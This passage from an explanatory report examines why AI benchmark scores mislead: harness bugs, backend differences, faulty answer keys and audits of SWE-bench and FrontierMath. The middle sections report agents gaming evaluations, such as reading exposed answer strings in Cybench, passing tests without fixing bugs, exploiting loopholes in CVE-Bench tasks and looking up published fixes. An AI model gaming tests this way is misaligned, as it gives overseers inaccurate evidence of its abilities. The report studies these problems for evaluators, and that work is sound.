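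After the fix, the gap shrank to 15 points, which Gringras attributes to remaining differences in how the replies were formatted. He estimates the bug had caused errors of 32 to 41 points. He found it by reading the raw outputs beside their scores. His formal robustness check, which repeats an analysis under many combinations of reasonable choices, had not caught it. The main study avoided the bug because its code accepted only letters that were among the options. He had written the side test later, under more time pressure.

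Reading the outputs also exposed a second bug. The code that loaded the *BBQ* questions had left out the answer options, so every model in every framework chose "unknown" 0% of the time. The result looked as if the frameworks made models much more biased. All three frameworks got their questions from the same code, so their agreement didn't confirm the result, though a reader might reasonably have thought it did.

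Gringras reports several problems with the main study. He discarded 2,000 answers on the sycophancy test because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the intended Gemini 3 Pro. In an earlier version of the paper, he identified refusals with a keyword rule, which he now says would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings. He also built much of the software with Opus 4.6, one of the models he was testing, and asks for an independent team to repeat the work with software built by another model. Leaving out Opus 4.6 reduces the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points.

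### The software that runs the model

The harness relies on an *inference backend*, the software that loads a model and computes its output. People who run open models can choose between many backends, which in principle do the same calculations. But computers round numbers, and two backends that add them in a different order get slightly different results. Occasionally this changes which word the model produces next. Every later word depends on the earlier ones, so a rounding difference can lead to a different answer.

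In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five open models with five backends and a reference program. They removed the usual randomness by always taking the model's most probable next token. The largest gap was 16.6 points, for a small reasoning model from DeepSeek on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular backend for running models on personal computers.

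That gap is an extreme case. Without Ollama, scores for the same model and test ranged over about 5 points, and for a larger model, Qwen3 30B, all six programs gave scores within a tenth of a point of each other. The models' rankings also mostly stayed the same. With one backend, two models swapped places on GPQA's hardest questions, but the new leader was ahead by half a point, or one question out of 198.

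Similar total scores can hide many disagreements on individual questions. With the DeepSeek model, Ollama and the reference program gave different answers to 27% of the mathematics problems, considerably more than the difference in score. Pape and colleagues also found that the success rate of prompts designed to defeat the model's safety training varied by 8.9 points between backends. A developer who tests a model on one backend and releases it on another would not see these differences.

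Rounding is only one cause of differing scores. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, compared a standard Hugging Face library with LangChain, which runs on top of it. Both used the same engine and the same copy of the model, yet scores for a small Llama model differed by an average of 4.9 points across 14 measures. The researchers attribute this to how LangChain prepares the prompt. Scores for a small Gemma model from Google hardly changed with any of the backends.

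Default settings also cause scores to differ. If the user doesn't choose a maximum length for answers, the backend vLLM stops after 16 tokens, the Hugging Face library stops after 20, and Ollama sets no limit. An evaluator who accepts the defaults could therefore compare complete answers with ones cut off after a dozen words. Masoudian and colleagues estimate that about 39% of the variance between backends under default settings remains when every backend uses the same settings with no randomness. Evaluators could avoid most of the rest by choosing the settings themselves.

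Both studies test fairly small open models on single questions, and the models in the second have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Neither study tests agents on long tasks, where small differences would have more time to build up. The largest commercial models run on their developers' servers, so an outside evaluator can't choose the backend and often can't find out what it is.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

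In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning benchmarks, published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

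The first score comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it keep notes between moves. The second comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. This harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long.

The two headline scores also came from runs with different amounts of reasoning, but this hardly matters. At the maximum setting, the model scored 98.6% with the adapter and 62.7% without it. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% without it. The adapter runs also cost less, at about $17,000 compared with $26,000 at the maximum setting.

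OpenAI had already published an explanation for gaps like this one in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Two OpenAI staff members were puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model therefore had to work out the game again each time from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

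OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it recommends and sells access to its own newer interface. But the explanation is specific enough to test, and ARC Prize's later results fit it well. Other companies make similar claims. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one most evaluators use.

ARC Prize deliberately keeps the Standard harness plain so that it can compare models from different companies, and believes that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter measures how well a model does with the support its maker provides. Its higher score is more informative for somebody who wants to know how much a product can do, or how much harm it could do. A dangerous-capability test that discarded a model's reasoning after every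 step could greatly understate the danger.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced the model's 99.9% score. Many people compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the technology news site made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over 7.8%. TNW also reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level of the benchmark, so GPT-6 Astra was not the only model whose standard score greatly understated what it could do with help.

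### Should everyone use the same harness?

Mistaken comparisons like this are the strongest argument for a common harness. If every developer used the same software with the same settings, a difference between two models' scores would be easier to interpret. Epoch AI found that prompts and settings differed across four public implementations of GPQA's hardest questions, even though it is one of the simplest tests to implement. It also warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning the setup until the score looks good.

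A common harness might also have fewer bugs, because more people would use it and could read its code. A fix to shared software reaches all its users. METR replaced a tool that it maintained alone with one that many organisations use.

The main argument against a common harness is that any fault in it affects everyone who uses it. As an invented example, suppose ten developers each have their own harness, and each harness has a 10% chance of a serious fault. On average, one of the ten gets a wrong result. If they all share a better harness with only a 2% chance of a serious fault, the average falls to 0.2. But the chance that all ten are wrong together rises to one in fifty, from one in ten billion with separate harnesses and independent faults. Sharing reduces the average number of errors but makes the remaining ones harder to notice, because nobody has a different result to compare with.

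That kind of comparison exposed the faulty document-summarising scores and the error in Hugging Face's image measure. If everyone had used the same code, there would have been no discrepancy to notice. Having many users also doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the code closely. Masters and colleagues found previously unreported problems in popular public projects, including Inspect.

A common harness doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because it can suit one model better than another. This apparently happened when GPT-4o and o3 scored higher under Vivaria. OpenAI argues that a generic harness disadvantages its models because they were trained to rely on their earlier reasoning. Epoch AI therefore favours using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading commercial products to find the limits of what AI can do. ARC Prize has adopted a similar approach and will now report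 results from both of its harnesses, clearly labelled.

But separate harnesses protect against errors only if someone runs the same model in two of them. Ten developers who each test their own model in a private harness have no overlapping results, so they get the extra bugs of separate software without being able to compare scores. A reasonable compromise is to use one common harness for most work and run a few models in a second one, as METR did with five models when it switched harnesses. To avoid shared errors, the second harness should also have its own grading code, or at least someone should read some of the outputs.

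## Re-examined test questions and run records

If two harnesses use the same wrong answer key, running a model in both can't reveal the error. Somebody has to examine the questions or read transcripts of the models' attempts. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly for tests that developers had already relied on for months or years.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each built from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write its own fix without access to the tests that will grade the fix. The people who originally repaired the bug wrote those tests to check their own solution.

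OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because many tasks in the original 2023 SWE-bench were unfair. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept the best 500. Scores on these tasks became a standard part of new model announcements.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). To find out whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), after the benchmark had been in use for 18 months.

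In 49 of the 82, the tests required a detail that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a repair that fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three although its description mentions only one. The remaining seven had assorted problems. Nearly all of these faults produce false fails, and the three reviewers in 2024 missed all of them.

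If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the leading model's 80.9%. The test could therefore have caused much of the apparent slowdown. But the true maximum could be higher, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the project's release notes, which included a requirement missing from the task description.

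This is *contamination*, where a model's training data included a test's questions or answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two effects don't simply cancel out. If a task has a hidden requirement, a model that remembers the fix can pass while a more skilful model fails because it has never seen the fix.

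OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt that this effect is growing. They estimated which tasks a model had seen by testing whether it could complete rare lines of code from a project, and whether the fix was still in that project's code when the training data ended. Removing those tasks lowered the success rates of ten leading entries by more than a fifth on tasks of medium difficulty, but the drop shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. The remaining tasks may have been harder for other reasons, so these figures may overstate the effect of exposure.

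OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had looked for contamination in Pro and found less than in Verified, but it did not mention checking Pro's tests in its announcement. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit that included those tests. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks, using the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classified 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before looking at the automated analysis, and judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI put the figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of Pro about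 five months after making it.

Most of the faults in Pro cause it to reject valid solutions, but some of its tests check too little and accept incomplete ones. The engineers identified insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with only 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

The 80.3% score is itself evidence of false passes. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, but the best model passed about 587, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that check too little can explain about 69 of those passes. The model may have passed the others by happening to write what a strict test required, by reproducing the published fix from memory, or by looking it up, as Cursor found agents doing on this benchmark.

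OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests, because tests that wrongly fail correct solutions lower its models' scores. But it built one of these benchmarks and recommended the other, so the findings also count against its earlier judgement. It published specific examples from SWE-bench Verified that anyone can check.

### Errors in a secret mathematics test

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them secret so they don't end up in training data. The benchmark had been in use since late 2024. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

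The share was higher after people reviewed the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports a share of 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". All scores were higher on the corrected version, so the errors had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong. If every error made the stored answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the original test. Claude Fable 5, the leading model on the corrected version, scored 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems.

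The models' rankings hardly changed, so someone who had used FrontierMath to choose between two models would probably have made the same choice with the corrected version. But the original version would have led someone judging how close AI was to research-level mathematics to underestimate the models considerably.

Secrecy probably made the errors harder to find. Only 12 problems are public, so outside mathematicians couldn't check the rest and report wrong answers. Anyone can inspect SWE-bench's tasks, but models can also memorise them. Epoch AI carried out this review of its own benchmark, which received funding from OpenAI. OpenAI also has exclusive access to some of the problems. The review is therefore not an independent check, but Epoch AI had little to gain from announcing so many errors, which makes the result more believable.

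### What a sample of failures can show

OpenAI's 59.4% is the share of faulty tasks among those its engineers examined, not among all SWE-bench Verified tasks. The engineers looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed, and tasks with unfair tests are bound to be overrepresented in that group. The table lists the two rates separately.

| Benchmark | What the audit examined closely | Faulty items | Share of examined items | Known share of the whole set |
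|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, which o3 often failed | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, which an automated filter flagged | 200 or 249 | 70% or 87% | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | 147 | 42% | 42% |

For the two coding benchmarks, the last column is a minimum because the engineers did not re-examine the other tasks. Reviewers also can't find false passes by examining only failures. To estimate a whole benchmark's error rate, they need a random sample that includes tasks the models passed.

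A large audit of physics tests has the same limitation. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited physicists to review questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had got wrong on every attempt. Three of those four draw on existing exercises and exams, and on these three the physicists attributed four of the 152 failures they reviewed to the model. The other 148 came from a faulty question, a wrong answer key or a grader that rejected a correct answer.

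In one question from the benchmark PHYBench, four identical balls each have weight *P*, and the task is to find the tension in a rope around three of them. GPT-5.6 Sol answered *P*/(3√6). The answer key had (√6/18)*P*, which is the same quantity written differently. PHYBench's grader measures how far apart two written expressions are, and it gave the model no credit.

Mistakes like this can also change which model looks best. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.5%. After the corrections, they scored 89.9% and 90.2%. Gemini's 20-point lead probably came from differences in how the two models tended to write formulas.

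The corrected scores need careful reading, because for four of the benchmarks the physicists removed flawed questions instead of repairing them. The physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written by experts, shrank from 202 questions to 116, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But removing any 86 questions that the model always failed, flawed or not, would have raised its score to about 82%. The rise is therefore no extra evidence that the questions were flawed, and that claim depends on the physicists' judgement of each one. The physicists also used one model's failures to choose which questions to review, which could favour that model in later comparisons.

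The result for CritPt, a set of research-level problems, is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score was 32.3% on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues did not have the official answers, so their physicists worked out their own for the 56 problems they could cover. The model scored 82.6% against those answers, even before anyone repaired a question. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the original evaluation. That is plausible given what they found elsewhere, but the 56 problems may have been easier than the rest, or some of the new answers may be wrong. The obvious next step would be to compare the new answers with the official ones.

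Audit software can also fail without warning. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes an attempt to test benchmarks by changing the format of their questions. An older piece of code altered nearly all of the questions in *BBQ* and in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but the code that prepared the questions for scoring ignored every change. The models would have received the original questions each time, and their steady scores would have looked like evidence that the benchmark was robust.

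### What transcripts add

Even when a test question is sound, something that happens during the run can make the score misleading. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of agent transcripts and compared their findings with reports from other evaluators. They group the threats to credible evaluation under three questions.

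One question is whether a test score reflects what the model can do, which researchers call *internal validity*. The score will be too high if the agent finds the answer online, and too low if it lacks a necessary tool. A second question is whether the ability would carry over to real use, which is called *external validity*. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests, often for poor code quality. The third is whether the agent did anything harmful along the way. In one evaluation, agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

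Kirgis and colleagues demonstrate the approach on the airline section of τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer and must follow a written policy. They used runs from 13 models and measured the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five.

The researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which stronger agents did relatively worse. Worse results from stronger agents are suspicious because those agents may be following the instructions more faithfully than the answer key does. Two AI models then read the failed runs together with the policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent should have passed. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand because the AI models had flagged many sound tasks.

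Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading, such as a customer's date of birth that differed between the database and the answer key. In the other nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. An agent could pass those nine only by breaking the policy, so a developer who used these scores to choose between models would have been rewarding policy violations.

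Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that agents had succeeded five times out of five on fewer than 2% of the removed tasks, so removing them was bound to roughly double the average. An earlier review of the same 50 tasks by a team at Amazon supports the diagnosis better than the higher score does. Kirgis and colleagues discovered that review only after finishing their own. The Amazon team had flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues flagged, and the two teams agreed on 41 of the 50. That is good agreement for two separate reviews, but careful people can still disagree about whether a question is fair.

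The transcripts also showed how the agents responded in 13 of the sound tasks, where the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline that knew only the scores could easily have picked the agent more likely to give improper refunds.

### CORE-Bench and faults that appear late

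CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. In the benchmark's best-known correction, in late 2025, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95%. Most of that rise had a cause other than manual review, which had seemed to explain it.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's own team at Princeton, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. With Anthropic's Claude Code it scored 78%, before any change to the grading. Manual review then raised the score to 95%, so the scaffold accounts for 36 of the 53 points gained and the review for 17. The team's leaderboard pages, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*, list the first two scores as 42.22% and 77.78%.

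Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 also did better with Claude Code as the scaffold, but Opus 4.1 did worse, scoring 42% compared with 51% in CORE-Agent. The Princeton team doesn't know why, but suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code. METR found that Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 no such advantage, though on different tasks.

The review found problems with nine tasks. The team had run each paper's code three times and used the results to calculate the range of answers it would accept from an agent. This allows for some random variation, but if the code gives exactly the same result every time, the range has no width, and an agent whose answer differs only by a tiny rounding error fails. Other tasks had instructions with more than one reasonable reading. The team changed eight verdicts to correct and removed one task because the paper's data was no longer online.

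(The counts don't quite add up. A score of 77.78% corresponds to 35 of 45 tasks, so eight more passes and one fewer task would make 43 of 44, or 98%. The post reports 95% and two remaining failures.)

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had found the grading errors and told the Princeton team about them. He hadn't helped build the benchmark, which probably made its faults easier for him to see, but his employer makes the model that benefited. The Princeton team then spent three days checking his results. Neither side's work alone was an independent check, but together they come fairly close to one, at least for errors that lower the score.

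These faults had been in the benchmark from the start, but the best agents scored about 20% when the team built it, so there were few correct solutions to misgrade. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 18% of correct solutions, or roughly eight tasks in 44. If an agent truly succeeds 20% of the time, only about 4% of its recorded failures are grading errors, and someone who read ten of those failures would most likely find no errors. If another agent truly succeeds 95% of the time, about 77% of its recorded failures are grading errors, and a reader would notice almost at once.

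Stronger agents also do things the designers did not expect. Opus 4.5 often solved a CORE-Bench task with a valid method slightly different from the one the team had in mind, and the grader marked it wrong. Stronger agents are better at finding unintended shortcuts too, so the rate of false passes can rise with ability.

This pattern helps explain why so many corrections came in 2026, when models were reaching top scores on the older tests. It is also a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer most needs such a test to work when a model first becomes able to do the dangerous task, but until then hardly any run has shown whether the grader would mark a success as correct. Running the reference solution through the grader only partly checks this.

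### Transcript reviews at two government institutes

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the records of its past evaluations for cheating. It used a tool built on a language model, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating that the tool reported. One discovery was a fault in CAISI's own test files for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent has to recover a secret string. Agents had come across one of these strings in a configuration file that was accidentally within their reach. A grader that checks only whether the string is right can't distinguish this from a successful attack.

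Successful cheating was otherwise fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. On the 40 Cybench tasks, GPT-5 found a published solution three times, o3 once, and the other models never. Of 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five by satisfying the tests without properly fixing the bug, which raised its score by about one percentage point.

CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws, was more vulnerable to loopholes. CAISI used 15 of its tasks, and several models produced the required effect without exploiting the intended flaw. Each task is worth almost seven percentage points, so loopholes in two or three could change the result a lot.

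Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench challenge, for example, and none succeeded. Failed attempts don't affect the score, but they show how a model behaves when it is stuck. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases. Its figures also come from 2025 models. Cursor's later results on SWE-bench Pro suggest that newer agents can gain far more from looking up published fixes.

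UK AISI looked mainly for the opposite error, failures that do not reflect a lack of ability. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 runs in which nine models attempted 71 hacking challenges. One model refused to take part in 10% of its attempts. Another triggered its provider's filter for forbidden requests in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks and declared them unsolvable, and two called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a tool call in every turn.

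A pass rate counts refusals and blocked requests as ordinary failures. If a model could solve half of the challenges but a filter blocked 30% of its attempts at random, it would score 35%. That may be a fair estimate of what an ordinary customer could do with the model, but it would understate the danger from someone who had found a way around the filter. Because the transcripts record both refusals and blocked requests, an evaluator can report them separately.

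The two institutes have since worked with other evaluators on a guide to building and checking transcript-reading tools, described in CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. The guide includes examples using Inspect Scout, an open-source tool from UK AISI and the company Meridian Labs. Such tools make it practical to search thousands of long transcripts, if the AI model reading them is reliable enough.

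### How to count a run in which the model cheated

An evaluator who finds that a model cheated must still decide how to score it. When METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs with cheating. The highest estimate is over 20 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same model and the same recorded behaviour.

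As with crashed runs, the score depends on how the evaluator counts runs with cheating. Suppose a model succeeds without cheating in 40 of 100 runs, succeeds by cheating in 20 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator excludes the cheating runs. Time horizons can differ much more, because they depend heavily on a few long tasks.

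Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, though it may have been able to and taken the easier route. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved them honestly, or that taking the shortcut is just as good. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others, but models may cheat more on tasks they find hard.

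Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, where a shortcut may not exist. This is their reply to people who would count any success because only results matter in the real world. CAISI similarly rules out successes that rely on information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates. A real target's computer doesn't contain a file with the test's answer in it, so finding one is weak evidence that an agent can break in. But real targets do have careless configurations and unexpected weaknesses, and an agent that exploits one instead of the intended flaw has shown a skill that an attacker could use.

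A transcript can show which of these happened, but not whether the model would have succeeded without the shortcut. Evaluators can find out by closing the shortcut and rerunning the task, as Cursor did on SWE-bench Pro. Rerunning is expensive for tasks that take an agent many hours, and the agent may find another shortcut. Until evaluators have rerun the task, the most informative report gives the result under each rule and the number of runs affected.

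## Experiments on trust in automated aids and on duplicate checks

Faults stayed in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath for about 18 months while people relied on the scores. Psychologists have studied why people with an automated aid stop checking for themselves, and software engineers have tested how much a second, separately written program protects against errors. These experiments come from aviation, medicine, software engineering and brain imaging, and none observed staff at AI developers. They can show that a kind of mistake is common among capable people, but not how often it happens at a company that tests AI models.

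### Students and pilots with an automated aid

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of checking for oneself. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on this bias with 80 students. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the experiment as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help.

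The students flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed another whenever a gauge went into its red zone. Each student had 100 of these events to respond to. Half the students also had an aid on the screen that announced each event and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

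The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It gave no prompt for six and made recommendations that the instruments contradicted for the other six. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on this research, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt (41%), while students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

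Excessive faith in the aid doesn't fully explain this. The students thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. A better predictor was how strongly they felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map. Those who felt it more made more errors of both kinds.

Students with the aid still did better across all 100 events. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, they responded correctly 94% of the time, compared with 82% for students without it. Someone who looked only at the average would have rightly concluded that the aid was worth having, and had no reason to suspect that it had created a new kind of error.

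These were students taking part for course credit, but professionals make similar mistakes. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit display showed a false message that an engine was on fire. Aviation Today reports that virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. The pilots wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong recommendations from an AI system made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience.

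An evaluation harness can fail in the same two ways. It can drop crashed runs without counting them, which is like the missing prompt, or it can give a wrong verdict, which is like the wrong recommendation. Evaluators have more time than the students, who had only ten seconds to react to a gauge, but checking is much more work for them. The students had perfectly reliable instruments on the same screen, whereas an evaluator may have to read hundreds of pages of transcripts and judge whether an unfamiliar solution is valid.

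### Training, accountability and workload

Skitka tested whether telling people to check would reduce both kinds of error, with another 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. One group was told that they could verify the aid's recommendations, and another that they had to. A third was told that people tend to make these errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" also appeared with every recommendation.

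Only the training about the errors made students less likely to follow wrong recommendations. Students who received it followed 43% of them, compared with 64% for those who knew they could verify and 55% for those who had to. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, and the "Verify" prompt had no significant effect. Nothing Skitka tried reduced the share of events that students missed, which averaged 31%, perhaps because a missing recommendation, unlike a wrong one, gives people nothing to check.

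Adding a second person didn't significantly reduce either kind of error, although both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring. The second student also had to solve multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, so the experiment didn't test a partner who only monitored. But a reviewer at a company usually has other work too. If two colleagues look at the same score from the same harness, each may assume the other has checked it.

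Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated flights and found that holding some of them accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected signals that had not been there. An evaluator's sincere statement that they checked the results may therefore be weak evidence unless there is a record of the check.

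Skitka's experiments did not vary time pressure, but research on workload suggests what its effect might be. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people monitor automation poorly when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes for attention. An evaluation team preparing for a launch may well be working under those conditions, though nobody has measured this.

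### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If people are poor at checking software, perhaps other software can do it. Engineers proposed this decades ago in the form of *N-version programming*, in which several people write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority result. The expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently. If two programs each fail once in a thousand cases, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail together only once in a million.

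Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before entering the experiment.

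Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which others had already tested on several million cases. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

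Some of these joint failures came from the same misunderstanding. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one student wrote a test for whether three points lie on a straight line and forgot one of the two possible cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification.

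Separate programs still helped. In the million tests, a single program failed about 700 times on average, while a majority of three voting programs failed about 40 times. If failures had been independent, a majority would have failed about once, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated majority failures by a factor of roughly 40.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a prominent supporter of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that it used a small problem, casual classroom methods and too little testing, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before final testing, and one more among the five that later tests exposed.

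In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that counting identical faults doesn't settle the question, because voting fails when programs go wrong on the same input. In their experiment, even seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code could make programs fail together. They add that the UCLA team hadn't published how often its programs failed, and that its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ.

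Both sides were defending their own work, so a later study led by NASA is more persuasive. It used 20 programs from four universities and a development method closer to UCLA's, and it also found that failures were not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team. But in 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Michael Lyu was another of the original critics.

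Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for their particular problem, and most of their programmers had little professional experience. Even so, their result shows that nobody should assume independence without testing it. The question has become practical again because, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, language models have made extra versions of a program cheap. A developer could now get a second harness in an afternoon, but if the same model writes both, they may well share mistakes.

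### How shared errors weaken a second check

Suppose that two checks look for the same kind of error. The first misses a share m₁ of the errors and the second a share m₂. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if a miss by one tells you nothing about the other. Then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

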